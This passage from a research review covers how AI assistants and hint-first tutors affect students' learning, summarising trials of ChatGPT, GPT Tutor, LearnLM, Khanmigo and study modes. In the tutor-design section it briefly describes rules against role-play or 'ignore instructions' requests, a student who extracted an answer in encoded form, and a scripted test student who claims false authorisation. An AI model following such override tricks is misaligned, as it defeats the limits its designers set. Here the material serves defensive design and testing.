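Contractor and Reyes's results by type of use are even less certain. Students who had ChatGPT do the work for them wrote much better essays with it but had no advantage without it a week later. They made up only 9% of the students who used the account, or about six people. Students who had it both explain the topic and do some of the work gained the most on the first test, so having an assistant write some of the text doesn't always harm learning.

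Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, may have found the same kind of sorting among competitive programmers. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for possible signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries after an error. Other habits, such as choosing easier problems, can produce similar signs, and the timing of the shift towards this style didn't closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, or ChatGPT.

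After ChatGPT's release, most users with a stronger AI-like style improved less. A style one standard deviation more AI-like was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. The association was weaker and not statistically significant among users who had competed in either of two international contests that ban AI and supervise their finals. In one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, newer competitors who had shifted further towards the AI-like style were on teams that scored somewhat higher (p = 0.055).

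Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, selected people who had used it to practise more effectively and eliminated those who had used it to avoid practice. The same style of practice could therefore be associated with slower progress on an open website and better results among finalists. This is plausible, but the data can't show that AI made the finalists better, since they might have improved anyway.

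### Effects over months and years

Most of the trials tested people within an hour or a week. Fan describes a longer one by Barcaui, in which 120 participants took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally, so at least some losses last beyond the session.

The ALEKS records cover a longer period. To see whether students were also learning less, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at 6,698 answers from supervised placement exams, using only questions that the software had picked at random. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a question that 70% of students used to get right, that is a fall to about 64%, though the true fall could be anywhere from less than one percentage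 point to about 13.

In unsupervised exams, the odds of a right answer rose by 85% by the same method. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use explains both results. AI use certainly looks like the reason for the rise, but the fall under supervision could have a separate cause. For example, students could be reading less well, which would hurt their results on word problems more than on graph problems, and also using AI whenever nobody is watching. The best evidence against this is that results on the two kinds of problem had moved in parallel before ChatGPT came out. The records also don't show which students used AI, so they describe a change in whole year groups.

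In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China over 30 months. Students reported the month they first used generative AI, and the researchers compared each student's scores before and after that month with those of students who never started.

Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%. Losses on entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size, which was 24% for high school and 18% for college. Strömberg and colleagues think the delay arises because entrance exams cover several years of material, much of which recent users had learned before they had AI.

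The fall in monthly exam scores was 1.4 standard deviations, five times the immediate gain at Middlebury. The figure is this large partly because Strömberg and colleagues averaged scores over seven to nine subjects, which narrows the spread between students. Measured within a single subject, the loss is about half as large, which is still very large for education.

Students chose when to start using AI, so some might have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such collapses were rare without AI. Only five students who weren't using it saw their scores drop by more than 20% within six months. The scores of future users and non-users had also followed nearly the same path until the month the users started. Differences between students are therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, though its exact size is doubtful.

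The two-year figures for entrance exams are much weaker evidence. Students who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started by mid-2023, when very few of their classmates had. They may have been unusual, and their tools were worse than later ones. The average loss on entrance exams across all users, many of whom had started recently, was about 7%. The monthly exams also show some sign of adaptation. The loss after five months of use shrank from around 25% for students who reached that point in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025.

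About 81% of AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI and still got high marks, which suggests that they were copying answers. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams, and had not been better students beforehand. This agrees with the evidence on study time, but it doesn't prove that students who copy would do as well if they slowed down. Students who keep working when they could copy may differ in ways that earlier marks don't show.

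### People who already have the skill

The best-known evidence that professionals can lose skills when they use AI comes from medicine. Yao cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI to help, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the fall. The AI helped doctors examine images and could not answer questions, so the study is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

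Brynjolfsson and colleagues, also cited by Yao, studied call-center workers during outages of an AI assistant that helped them answer customers. Workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they had it, perhaps because they had learned from its suggestions, though some of the improvement may have come from ordinary experience. Shen and Tamkin mention a study in which AI let consultants without technical training do data science. Once the AI was gone, they could no longer do it, so they had gained no lasting skill, though they hadn't lost any they already had.

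In one of two randomized trials in law, students who used AI early in their work did better later, even after the researchers took it away, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Midwest Frontier AI points out that the trial, which had about 100 students, compared using AI from the outset with using it only for final editing. It therefore provides more evidence about when to use AI than about whether using it teaches legal reasoning.

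The other trial involved practicing patent lawyers. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the researchers planned to give two thirds of the participants an AI drafting tool and training to use it, and to study both test assignments and real work for law firms that draft patents for Google. Yao reports that, over three months, Autor and colleagues found that the tool improved the drafts lawyers wrote with it. They also found that, on a later task without the tool, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not.

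Junior lawyers showed no average gain on the later task, but their performance varied more than that of the group without the tool. Autor and colleagues suggest that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. If so, an employer who looked only at the average would conclude that the tool made no difference, even though some trainees were falling behind.

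## Giving hints instead of answers

When an assistant gives hints but withholds the solution, students can't copy it. Such an assistant usually runs on the same kind of model as an ordinary one and differs mainly in the instructions its designers give the model before the student types anything. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, built one assistant of each kind on GPT-4 for a trial in a Turkish high school.

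In one exercise, students had to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The researchers gave this exercise to GPT Base, the ordinary assistant, and told it to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT Base usually gave one.

GPT Tutor, the hint-first assistant, had much stricter rules. It had to ask what the student had tried, start with as little help as possible and add more only if the student stayed stuck. It could never give the full solution, even if a student asked it to play a role or ignore its instructions. Teachers also supplied the correct solution, in four steps, and a list of likely mistakes with a response to each. For example, if a student read the slope of the original line as 2, the number in front of x, instead of 2/3, the model had to point out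 that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope.

These notes make the model less likely to mark correct work as wrong or teach a wrong method, but someone has to write them for every exercise. A general assistant has no such notes when a student uploads a photo of a worksheet, so it has to solve the problem itself. A model that has the full solution can also reveal it to the student. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons, has an AI tutor with a separate component that checks the math. The tutor gave away the answer half as often once this component checked only the steps the student had already done, instead of also solving the rest of the problem.

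Written rules may also fail when a frustrated student keeps asking for the answer. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university programming courses. The tutor enforces its rules from outside the model. Pisan ranks help on a ladder of eight rungs. The table applies this ladder to the sum 3/4 + 1/6, with invented examples.

| Rung | Kind of help | Example |
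|---|---|---|
| 0 | Encouragement only | "This one takes a few steps. Keep going." |
| 1 | Restating the problem | "You need to write the sum as one fraction." |
| 2 | Pointing to a concept | "Look at your notes on common denominators." |
| 3 | A question about the next step | "What number do 4 and 6 both divide into?" |
| 4 | The method in words | "Give both fractions the same denominator, then add the tops." |
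| 5 | A worked example of a different problem | "1/2 + 1/3 = 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6" |
| 6 | The solution with key parts left blank | "3/4 = ?/12 and 1/6 = ?/12" |
| 7 | The full solution | "9/12 + 2/12 = 11/12" |

Before each reply, ordinary software sets the highest level of hint the tutor may give. It bases this limit on the student's record of mastered topics and never reads the student's messages, so no message can raise the limit. Students who have mastered less get a higher limit, and only an instructor can unlock the full solution. A separate filter removes solution code from the replies. It also checks for disguised code, because someone once got the model to give the answer in an encoded form.

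Pisan tested the tutor on scripted students, including one who claimed that a teaching assistant had approved the request, and adjusted it until it met all its targets. No real students took part, so the tests show that the tutor can withhold answers but not that anyone learns from it.

In an invented exchange about 3/4 + 1/6, a student asks "what's the answer" and the assistant asks what she has tried. She types "4/10". The teacher's notes list this mistake, which comes from adding the tops and the bottoms, so the assistant asks whether 4/10 is more or less than 3/4. She sees that it is less, so her answer must be wrong. The assistant asks what number 4 and 6 both divide into, and she types "idk". The assistant then shows her how to add 1/2 and 1/3 instead of repeating the question, and she replies "so 12? 9/12 + 2/12 = 11/12". The assistant confirms the answer and asks why she chose 12.

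### More right answers in practice, but no gain in the exam

Bastani and colleagues ran their trial in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes, from grades 9 to 11. They assigned each class to GPT Base, GPT Tutor or no AI. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. The classes without AI practised with their notes and textbook. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards grades.

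For both AI groups in this table, the score is the average of the group without AI plus the effect that Bastani and colleagues estimated for that AI group.

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base (ordinary) | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor (hint-first) | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor, the hint-first version, raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. The estimated effect was −0.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. This is good evidence that GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm, and fairly good evidence that it didn't help much on the exam, even though students had just scored more than twice as high on matching practice problems.

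The students didn't notice either result. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. A company that relied on user surveys would conclude that its hints were working.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had the correct solutions. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Their analysis suggests that on problems it never got wrong, GPT Base would have raised practice scores by about 36 points, roughly as much as GPT Tutor did (34 points). The difference between 48% and 127% therefore seems to come mostly from the correct solutions rather than the hints.

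Bastani and colleagues think students did worse on the exam because they had copied answers from GPT Base. If its wrong answers had misled them, they should have lost the most points on exam problems matching those it often got wrong through faulty reasoning, but there was no clear sign of this. Students also caught simple arithmetic slips no better than errors of reasoning, which suggests they weren't reading the solutions closely. Wrong answers may still have contributed. The estimated exam loss was 3.5 points for problems that GPT Base never got wrong, compared with 5.4 overall, and the 3.5-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true loss could be zero.

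Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so an ordinary assistant would now probably raise practice scores much more.

The trial also can't show whether the hints would have helped later, because each exam came right after practice. Students who used GPT Tutor sent more messages than those who used GPT Base, and over the four sessions they learned to ask for help and try their own answers. That kind of practice might help more after a semester than after an hour.

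### Tutoring with a person checking every message

Google has trained a model called LearnLM for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that the LearnLM team ran with Eedi, a mathematics platform that many British schools use. The trial included 165 students aged 13 to 15 from five schools. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or a chat. The chat was randomly assigned to a human tutor or LearnLM. LearnLM was instructed to guide students towards finding their own mistake, and was given an explanation of the misunderstanding behind each wrong answer.

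| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human tutor checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutors outperformed pre-written hints by 26 points when students retried the same question, but by less than 5 points on the next unit, which students began without help.

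LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next unit was 5.5 points, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no real difference. Its 10-point lead over pre-written hints is much more certain, which supports using a conversation rather than a fixed hint. Because no group received full solutions or used an ordinary assistant, the trial doesn't test whether withholding the answer is better than giving it.

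It also doesn't show how LearnLM would do alone. An expert tutor, one of 17, read each message before the student saw it and could edit or replace it. The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review of their edits found only five factual errors. They most often stepped in to change the pace of the conversation so as not to exasperate the student, which accounted for 44.3% of the edits, or about one draft in nine. One tutor described students who had already got the answer and wanted to move on, while LearnLM kept asking them to explain it.

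Without supervision, the model would have sent those messages, and some students would presumably have stopped replying. The tutors could also combine LearnLM's questions with what they knew about the student, so LearnLM's lead over tutors working alone may be partly because students had two tutors instead of one.

### Study modes that users can switch off

Companies now offer hint-first versions of their general assistants. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the mode ran on written instructions to the model, much like GPT Tutor. OpenAI accepted that this would make the mode's behavior somewhat inconsistent and planned to train the behavior into its main models later. Google's *Guided Learning in Gemini* explains that the company created LearnLM because it had already decided that instructions were not enough. Google then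 built LearnLM's abilities into Gemini 2.5, the model behind its Guided Learning feature. Anthropic's Claude has a Learning Mode, which BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* describes as guiding students to an answer without doing the work for them.

Students can easily leave or skip study modes. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, a help page from November 2026, users turn the mode on by selecting Study from a menu and turn it off by deleting the word "Study" from the message box. The page also warns that ChatGPT may sometimes give a direct answer in study mode. In Gemini, according to Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*, users click Guided Learning before typing their question, so a student who doesn't want guidance can skip that step.

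Parents and some schools and universities can make ChatGPT's study mode harder to avoid. Parents can set Study hours, during which new chats on a teenager's linked account start in study mode. Some universities and schools can require it for ordinary chats on the accounts they manage, and the menu option then disappears. But Study hours don't apply to existing chats, so a teenager could ask in an old one instead. Neither setting covers custom versions of ChatGPT, chats inside project folders, or other companies' assistants.

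OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the company's own trial, in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some had one of two versions of study mode for sessions of about 40 minutes, and the others had Google Search and YouTube without AI summaries. Students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics. Neuroscience scores showed no distinguishable difference, though technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

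The microeconomics result is encouraging, but it is early and comes from a company testing its own product. More importantly, nobody in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes found that students at Middlebury learned slightly more with an ordinary assistant than without one, so an advantage over web search doesn't show that study mode's questions and hints made the difference.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a large university trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found that adding an AI tutor to courses lowered final grades by about 0.3 standard deviations. But instructors could choose between a tutoring mode and direct instruction, so the trial also leaves open whether hints work better than answers.

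### Two years with Khanmigo

The longest trial of a hint-first assistant tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor that Khan Academy launched in 2023. Khanmigo responds with hints, questions and prompts for the next step of the exercise on the screen, rather than answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports what happened when 18 middle schools in Tennessee used it from 2024 to 2026.

The schools already had daily sessions of 25 to 40 minutes for students who were behind in mathematics. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo available. The other grades continued with small-group teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the 18 schools, other practice software without an AI tutor.

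Students in the chosen grades did about 30 minutes of Khan Academy practice a week. Their mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year relative to the other grades, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain was 0.02 in the first year, which could easily be chance, and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more. The difference between the two years could also be chance.

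These effects are for the whole program, so we can't tell from them how much Khanmigo itself added. Oreopoulos and Low compared the gain per hour of practice with an earlier estimate for Khan Academy without the AI tutor. They found a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour. The earlier study had found 0.0047 on average, and 0.0086 in classes that were especially good at turning practice into mastered skills. The new gain could therefore have occurred without any contribution from Khanmigo, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a useful one.

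A better reason to doubt that the tutor did much is that students often practised without it. Oreopoulos and Low could match messages to exercises for 563 students in the second year. Of these, 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

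| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's questions, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", requests for the answer and similar | 12.6% |
| Jokes, chat and other off-task messages | 9.3% |

Students sent an average of 0.9 messages per exercise session, so they sent one with a question or some reasoning about once every eight sessions. The short answers are harder to interpret. If the tutor asks what number 4 and 6 both divide into, a student who types "12" may have thought hard or guessed, but has done what the tutor asked in either case.

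Among students who had the program, those who mastered more skills each week gained more, but those who chatted more did not gain more than others who mastered skills at the same rate. However, students chose how much to chat, and if a chat helped someone master a skill, this comparison would attribute the gain to the skill instead of the chat. It is therefore weaker evidence against Khanmigo than the small number of conversations.

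Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, replied in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He accepts that students rarely used Khanmigo, but argues that 0.14 standard deviations reflects the program's value better than 0.06 or 0.08. His argument is reasonable, since the lower figures include the roughly two in five students who left the remedial sessions during the study, often because they had caught up. In most schools, the study also compared the program with other software, which is a harder test than comparing it with nothing.

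However, Khan describes 0.14 as the result for students who stayed in the sessions throughout the second year, and Oreopoulos and Low did not calculate it that way. Comparing only those who stayed would have been unfair to the program, since the students it helped most were more likely to leave. Instead, they took the second-year effect on all the students they had assigned and divided it by the share of the time those students spent in the sessions:

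0.084 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.14.

This assumes that students got no benefit from the program after they left. If they kept some of their gains, the true effect of taking part is smaller. Both figures also cover Khan Academy practice and Khanmigo together, so neither shows whether AI hints help.

### Getting students to use the tutor

For most of the trial, students had to click an icon or a button such as "Tutor Me" to start a chat. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically shortly after the exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it, even after mistakes, so having to click was apparently not what had kept students from using it.

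After the trial ended, Khan Academy went further and gave schools a redesigned version in which Khanmigo is active throughout practice. Khan had earlier called the tutor a "non-event" for most students, and he told Chalkbeat, an education news organization, that the trial had shown "how much motivation matters". The trial's results don't apply to the redesign, but the January change is a reason not to expect much from simply making the tutor more visible.

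Requiring students to correct their mistakes may work better. Chalkbeat describes a smaller experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues in the same district, in which a chatbot appeared without being asked and students could move on only after answering correctly. Students with the chatbot worked more slowly and got more answers right. A week later, without it, they did slightly better than the comparison group, but this effect came from a single class, and Oreopoulos and Low call it small and imprecise.

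Students in the Eedi trial also needed little initiative to get help, because the chat began after a wrong answer. Oreopoulos and Low add that the platform presented the tutor as human. Students may feel more obliged to answer a person than a program, so the results might not carry over to a tutor they know is a machine.

A familiar voice might help too. The journalist Jill Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026) describes Goblins, a mathematics tutor that 6,000 middle school students in Arizona could use. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud with a cartoon version of their teacher. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, which is a lot for educational software, since perhaps 5% of students use a program as much as its makers recommend. But only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week. Those who solved at least two problems a week had higher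 test scores than similar students who did less, but they may simply have been more motivated.

Better hints can help students who start a conversation. In tests between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy gave Khanmigo a summary of each student's recent right and wrong answers. Students became 3.4% more likely to solve the next problem on the same skill without help. Reviewing an earlier skill that the student hadn't mastered raised that likelihood by 2.7%. These gains are small and were measured within minutes, and better hints don't help students who make a mistake and never open the chat.

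### Frustration and easier options

Some students ask for the answer because they know too little to use a hint. Others ask because they see no reason to work it out. Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase a Khanmigo conversation in which a student who had already got an exercise wrong said there was no point doing it again and asked for the answer. The objection was reasonable, because finding the answer would no longer improve the student's score. Khanmigo would have needed to offer a reason to continue, such as a similar problem that still counted.

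Pisan's ladder partly addresses this by allowing weaker students more help. A beginner can get a worked example of a different problem early on, while a stronger student gets only a question. Pisan also counts it as a failure if the checking model sends back more than 5% of the tutor's replies to honest requests for help, so that designers can't make a tutor safer just by having it refuse more. This seems sensible, but Pisan has not yet tested it on real students.

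There is little direct evidence that withholding answers hurts weaker students more than others. Bastani and colleagues found little or no support for differences in several planned comparisons between groups of students. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences by earlier test scores either, though their estimates could have missed moderate ones. The case for giving weaker students more help rests mainly on theories of learning and on tutors' observations. Eedi's tutors, for example, reported that frustrated students often "lost complete interest in the question".

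Students of any ability can also get the answer somewhere else. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and a staff member watched each class to make sure nobody opened another website. At home, a student who tires of a hint-first assistant's questions can paste the exercise into an ordinary assistant.

The Turkish results give a rough idea of what this could cost. Suppose a share x of a class switches to an ordinary assistant and loses as much as the students with GPT Base did, while the rest do as well as those with GPT Tutor. The average change in exam scores, in percentage points, is then

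−0.4(1 − x) − 5.4x = −0.4 − 5x.

If half the class switches, the average loss is 2.9 points, which is more than half the loss from giving everyone the ordinary assistant. The actual loss could be higher or lower, because the students who switch are unlikely to be typical. It also depends on the tutor's design, since a stricter tutor might protect the students who stay but lead more students to switch.

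## Letting users choose how much help they get

Users have less reason to switch away from an assistant that starts with hints if it also gives the full answer when asked. But then they can ask every time and skip the practice. Designers can influence how often that happens by changing what the assistant offers by default, adding a penalty for requesting answers, or showing users how they have been using it.

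### Hints by default, answers on request

Maier and colleagues built an assistant of this kind for an experiment with 704 adults in Britain. Participants practised ten fraction problems, such as (1/2 ÷ 3/5) − 1/9, and saw the correct answer after each one. They then took a six-question test without AI, which they had known about from the start.

The researchers instructed the assistant to give the least help that answered the request. Anyone who typed "I'm stuck" got the next step in words, without any new numbers. If people asked for the answer, they got it immediately, with a line or two of working. The researchers also instructed the assistant never to refuse such a request or make people ask twice. The underlying model tended to give complete answers unprompted, so they kept revising the instructions until it stopped doing so on 55 invented messages.

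In one conversation about the problem above, a participant asked how to work it out, and the assistant explained how to turn the division into a multiplication. The participant tried 1/3 and then 2/4. Both times the assistant replied only that the answer was wrong and the subtraction needed redoing. The participant then asked for the answer and got 13/18. The second hint had added nothing to the first, so asking was sensible, though a stricter assistant would have refused to answer.

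Among people who had only this assistant, 39% asked for at least one complete answer. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of people with GPT-5 said they used it mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly explains the difference. It may, but Liu and colleagues removed their assistant without warning, and people who expect a test have more reason to practise. All the AI groups in the newer experiment had the same default, so the experiment can't show what effect the default had.

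A default can also leave people with too little help. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a university platform on which students write study materials for each other, such as multiple-choice questions. Which version the 13,037 students got depended on the semester. When students could request a set of AI comments on a draft, the estimated rate of uptake was 14.1%. When AI help was an icon they could click while writing, it was 0.1%. When the platform prompted them to select the comments worth acting on and then opened a chat about those, it was 26.2%, and students could still skip these steps.

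The comparison is imperfect because the measure of uptake differed between versions and the last semester had a newer model. Still, an uptake of 0.1% shows that students hardly used the icon. They also rarely messaged Khanmigo, even after Khan Academy made it open automatically, so visibility alone is probably not enough. The more successful version gave students specific suggestions about their own drafts and a small decision to make about them.

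### Showing people their own habits

The main idea that Maier and colleagues tested was metacognitive feedback. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short note that the model had written from their chat history. It had three parts, and this invented example follows the same pattern:

> You asked for the complete answer soon after the problem appeared, before writing anything down, so you practiced reading a finished method rather than producing one yourself. Could you have said what to do with the division before you asked?

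A bar underneath showed who had done the working, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The model could not praise or blame people, say whether their answer was right, or advise them to ask for less help. The researchers wanted people to decide for themselves, because participants who cut back just to please the researchers would have made the feedback look effective.

Some participants had no AI. The rest had the assistant alone, with the feedback, with a points scheme that rewarded effort, or with both. The figures for full-answer requests exclude the first practice problem because the feedback began after it.

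| | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Practice score | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant with points for effort | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues compared everyone who got feedback with everyone who had the assistant but no feedback. Feedback reduced answer offloading (odds ratio 0.47) and improved unaided performance (odds ratio 1.51). It roughly halved the odds that a given person would ask for the answer to a given problem, where the odds are the chance of asking divided by the chance of not asking. The overall average changed less, from about 16.5% of problems to 11.5%, because people differed greatly in how often they asked. Scores on the unaided test rose by about five percentage points, or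 a third of a question.

Both results are borderline. The researchers had predicted the direction of each effect and used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in that direction. The p-values were 0.026 and 0.030, and two-sided tests would double these to just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The plausible ranges for the odds ratios are 0.22 to 1.00 for offloading and 0.98 to 2.33 for test answers, where 1 means no effect. A simpler analysis of each person's average gives a firmer result for offloading, a fall of 1 to 9 points, but not for test scores. So this is fairly good evidence that feedback makes people ask for fewer answers, and weaker evidence that they learn more.

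Feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting the habit of asking for full answers. Among people who got feedback, 38% asked for at least one full answer, almost the same as with the assistant alone. But after asking for one, people asked for the next one too 56% of the time with feedback, compared with 70% without it.

Fewer requests can't easily explain the whole gain on the test. Each extra ten percentage points of answer offloading went with 32% lower odds of getting a test question right. Even if offloading caused all of that, a fall of five points would raise the odds by a factor of only

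(1 ÷ 0.68)^0.5 ≈ 1.21,

which is less than half of the measured effect. The true figure may be lower still, since the researchers didn't measure how good people already were at fractions, and weaker people may have asked for more answers. The rest of the gain could be chance, or the notes could have made people think harder about the method. Feedback didn't make people measurably better at predicting their scores or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Some people may simply have felt watched, because a screen headed "Your AI use" can suggest disapproval however neutral the note is.

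The two groups that got feedback averaged about 65% on the test, the same as people who practised without AI. People who had the assistant but no feedback scored three points lower, which could easily be chance, so feedback prevented a small loss at best. The test came straight after a single practice session, and people might stop reading the feedback after a few weeks.

Maier and colleagues suggest that general assistants could give this kind of feedback without withholding help. In their example, an assistant has just solved a student's fifth calculus problem of the same type that week. It points out that it has made the key choice each time, which leaves the student with less practice for the exam, and offers a few problems on that step. This goes beyond what they tested, because the notes in the experiment could not mention future tests or suggest practice.

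### Making answers cost more

The points scheme awarded 10 points for a correct answer if the person had worked alone or asked only for hints, 5 if they had asked for a partial result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. People under this scheme asked for help on about a quarter fewer problems than people who had only the assistant. But the scheme didn't significantly reduce requests for full answers, and test scores were, if anything, lower.

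The scheme seems to have discouraged people from seeking help in general, even though hints carried no penalty. A reminder above each problem listed the point deductions for partial results and full answers but didn't mention that hints had none. One participant asked for a push in the right direction "so i easily earn 5 points", when a hint would have left all 10 available. A clearer reminder or the use of real money might have worked better.

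In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had participants pay for help. The 124 participants, all American graduates, solved logic puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without help available from a simulated AI, then alone again. Each click on the help button revealed the correct position of one object. In the middle phase, a solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, and each click cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. Five clicks revealed the whole solution, so a participant who used all five kept half a point at the low price and a tenth of a point at the high price.

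People made 6.67 requests on average at the low price and 3.33 at the high price, but the statistical support for this difference is weak. Wu and colleagues report a one-sided p-value below 0.10, which misses the usual standard. The evidence on learning is similarly weak. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help, and the gap between no AI and cheap help again reached only p < 0.10. The clearest difference was in speed. In the last phase, people who had had cheap help were as accurate as the others but took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 after expensive help and 92 after none.

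How long people worked alone before first asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. Each extra minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. People chose how long to wait, so the more determined ones might have waited longer and improved anyway. Still, the result suggests that instead of charging for help, an assistant could ask users for an attempt before giving the first hint, as some cognitive forcing functions do.

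### When the user attempts and the AI assesses

An assistant can also leave the whole task to the user and comment afterwards. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, tested this with 968 people in the United States, who practised comforting an AI partner in three four-minute chats. The partner played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. After each of the first two chats, some people got about 120 words of personal feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions. Others watched two short videos by a human coach, got both kinds of help, or got neither.

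A language model scored the chats on six habits, including acknowledging feelings and giving unsolicited advice. Compared with practice alone, the videos raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations, the AI coach by 0.98 and the two together by 1.26. The coach was absent during the chats, so these scores reflect unaided performance, though only minutes after the coaching and with an AI partner. People used a complete phrase the coach had recommended in only 1.3% of the later chats, so they weren't just repeating its lines.

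Gains varied a lot from person to person. About 22% of people with the AI coach improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those without feedback. Human judges who compared pairs of chats usually preferred the one the model had scored higher. Kumar and colleagues estimate that a judge would prefer a chat improved by the coach's average gain about two thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the judges' choices gives about 58%.

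Their results also show a problem with leaving it entirely to users to decide when they get help. After their chats, 87% of people thought they had shown good understanding of the other person's feelings, while the model's scores showed this for 9%. People's self-ratings were almost unrelated to their scores. Someone who believes she is doing well has no reason to ask for help, so a coach that waits for questions will miss many of the people who need it.

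Comments on people's own work can improve writing too. In a trial with 354 undergraduates, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*) found that students' essay revisions were 0.5 standard deviations better when teaching assistants could use AI suggestions in their comments than when they wrote the comments alone. The students had the comments in front of them as they revised, so the trial doesn't show that they became better writers.

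The wording of comments affects whether people act on them. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of AI comment over a semester with 329 students writing study questions. Directive comments were instructions, such as to make the shorter wrong options as detailed as the right one. Reflective comments were questions, such as whether all the wrong options belonged to the same category. (The researchers call these "metacognitive", but they concern the draft, not the student's use of AI.) The third kind mixed the two.

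Students revised 21.1% of drafts after directive comments, 12.1% after reflective ones and 27.5% after a mixture of the two. Reflective comments led to significantly fewer revisions than either alternative, while the difference between the other two could be due to chance. A question apparently isn't enough for students who don't know how to act on it. But the extra revisions didn't lead to detectably better work, and students' confidence in their work didn't differ significantly either. Fan counts this trial among the evidence that the design of AI help changes what people can do unaided, but the trial never tested what students could do without comments.

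### A mentor for professional work

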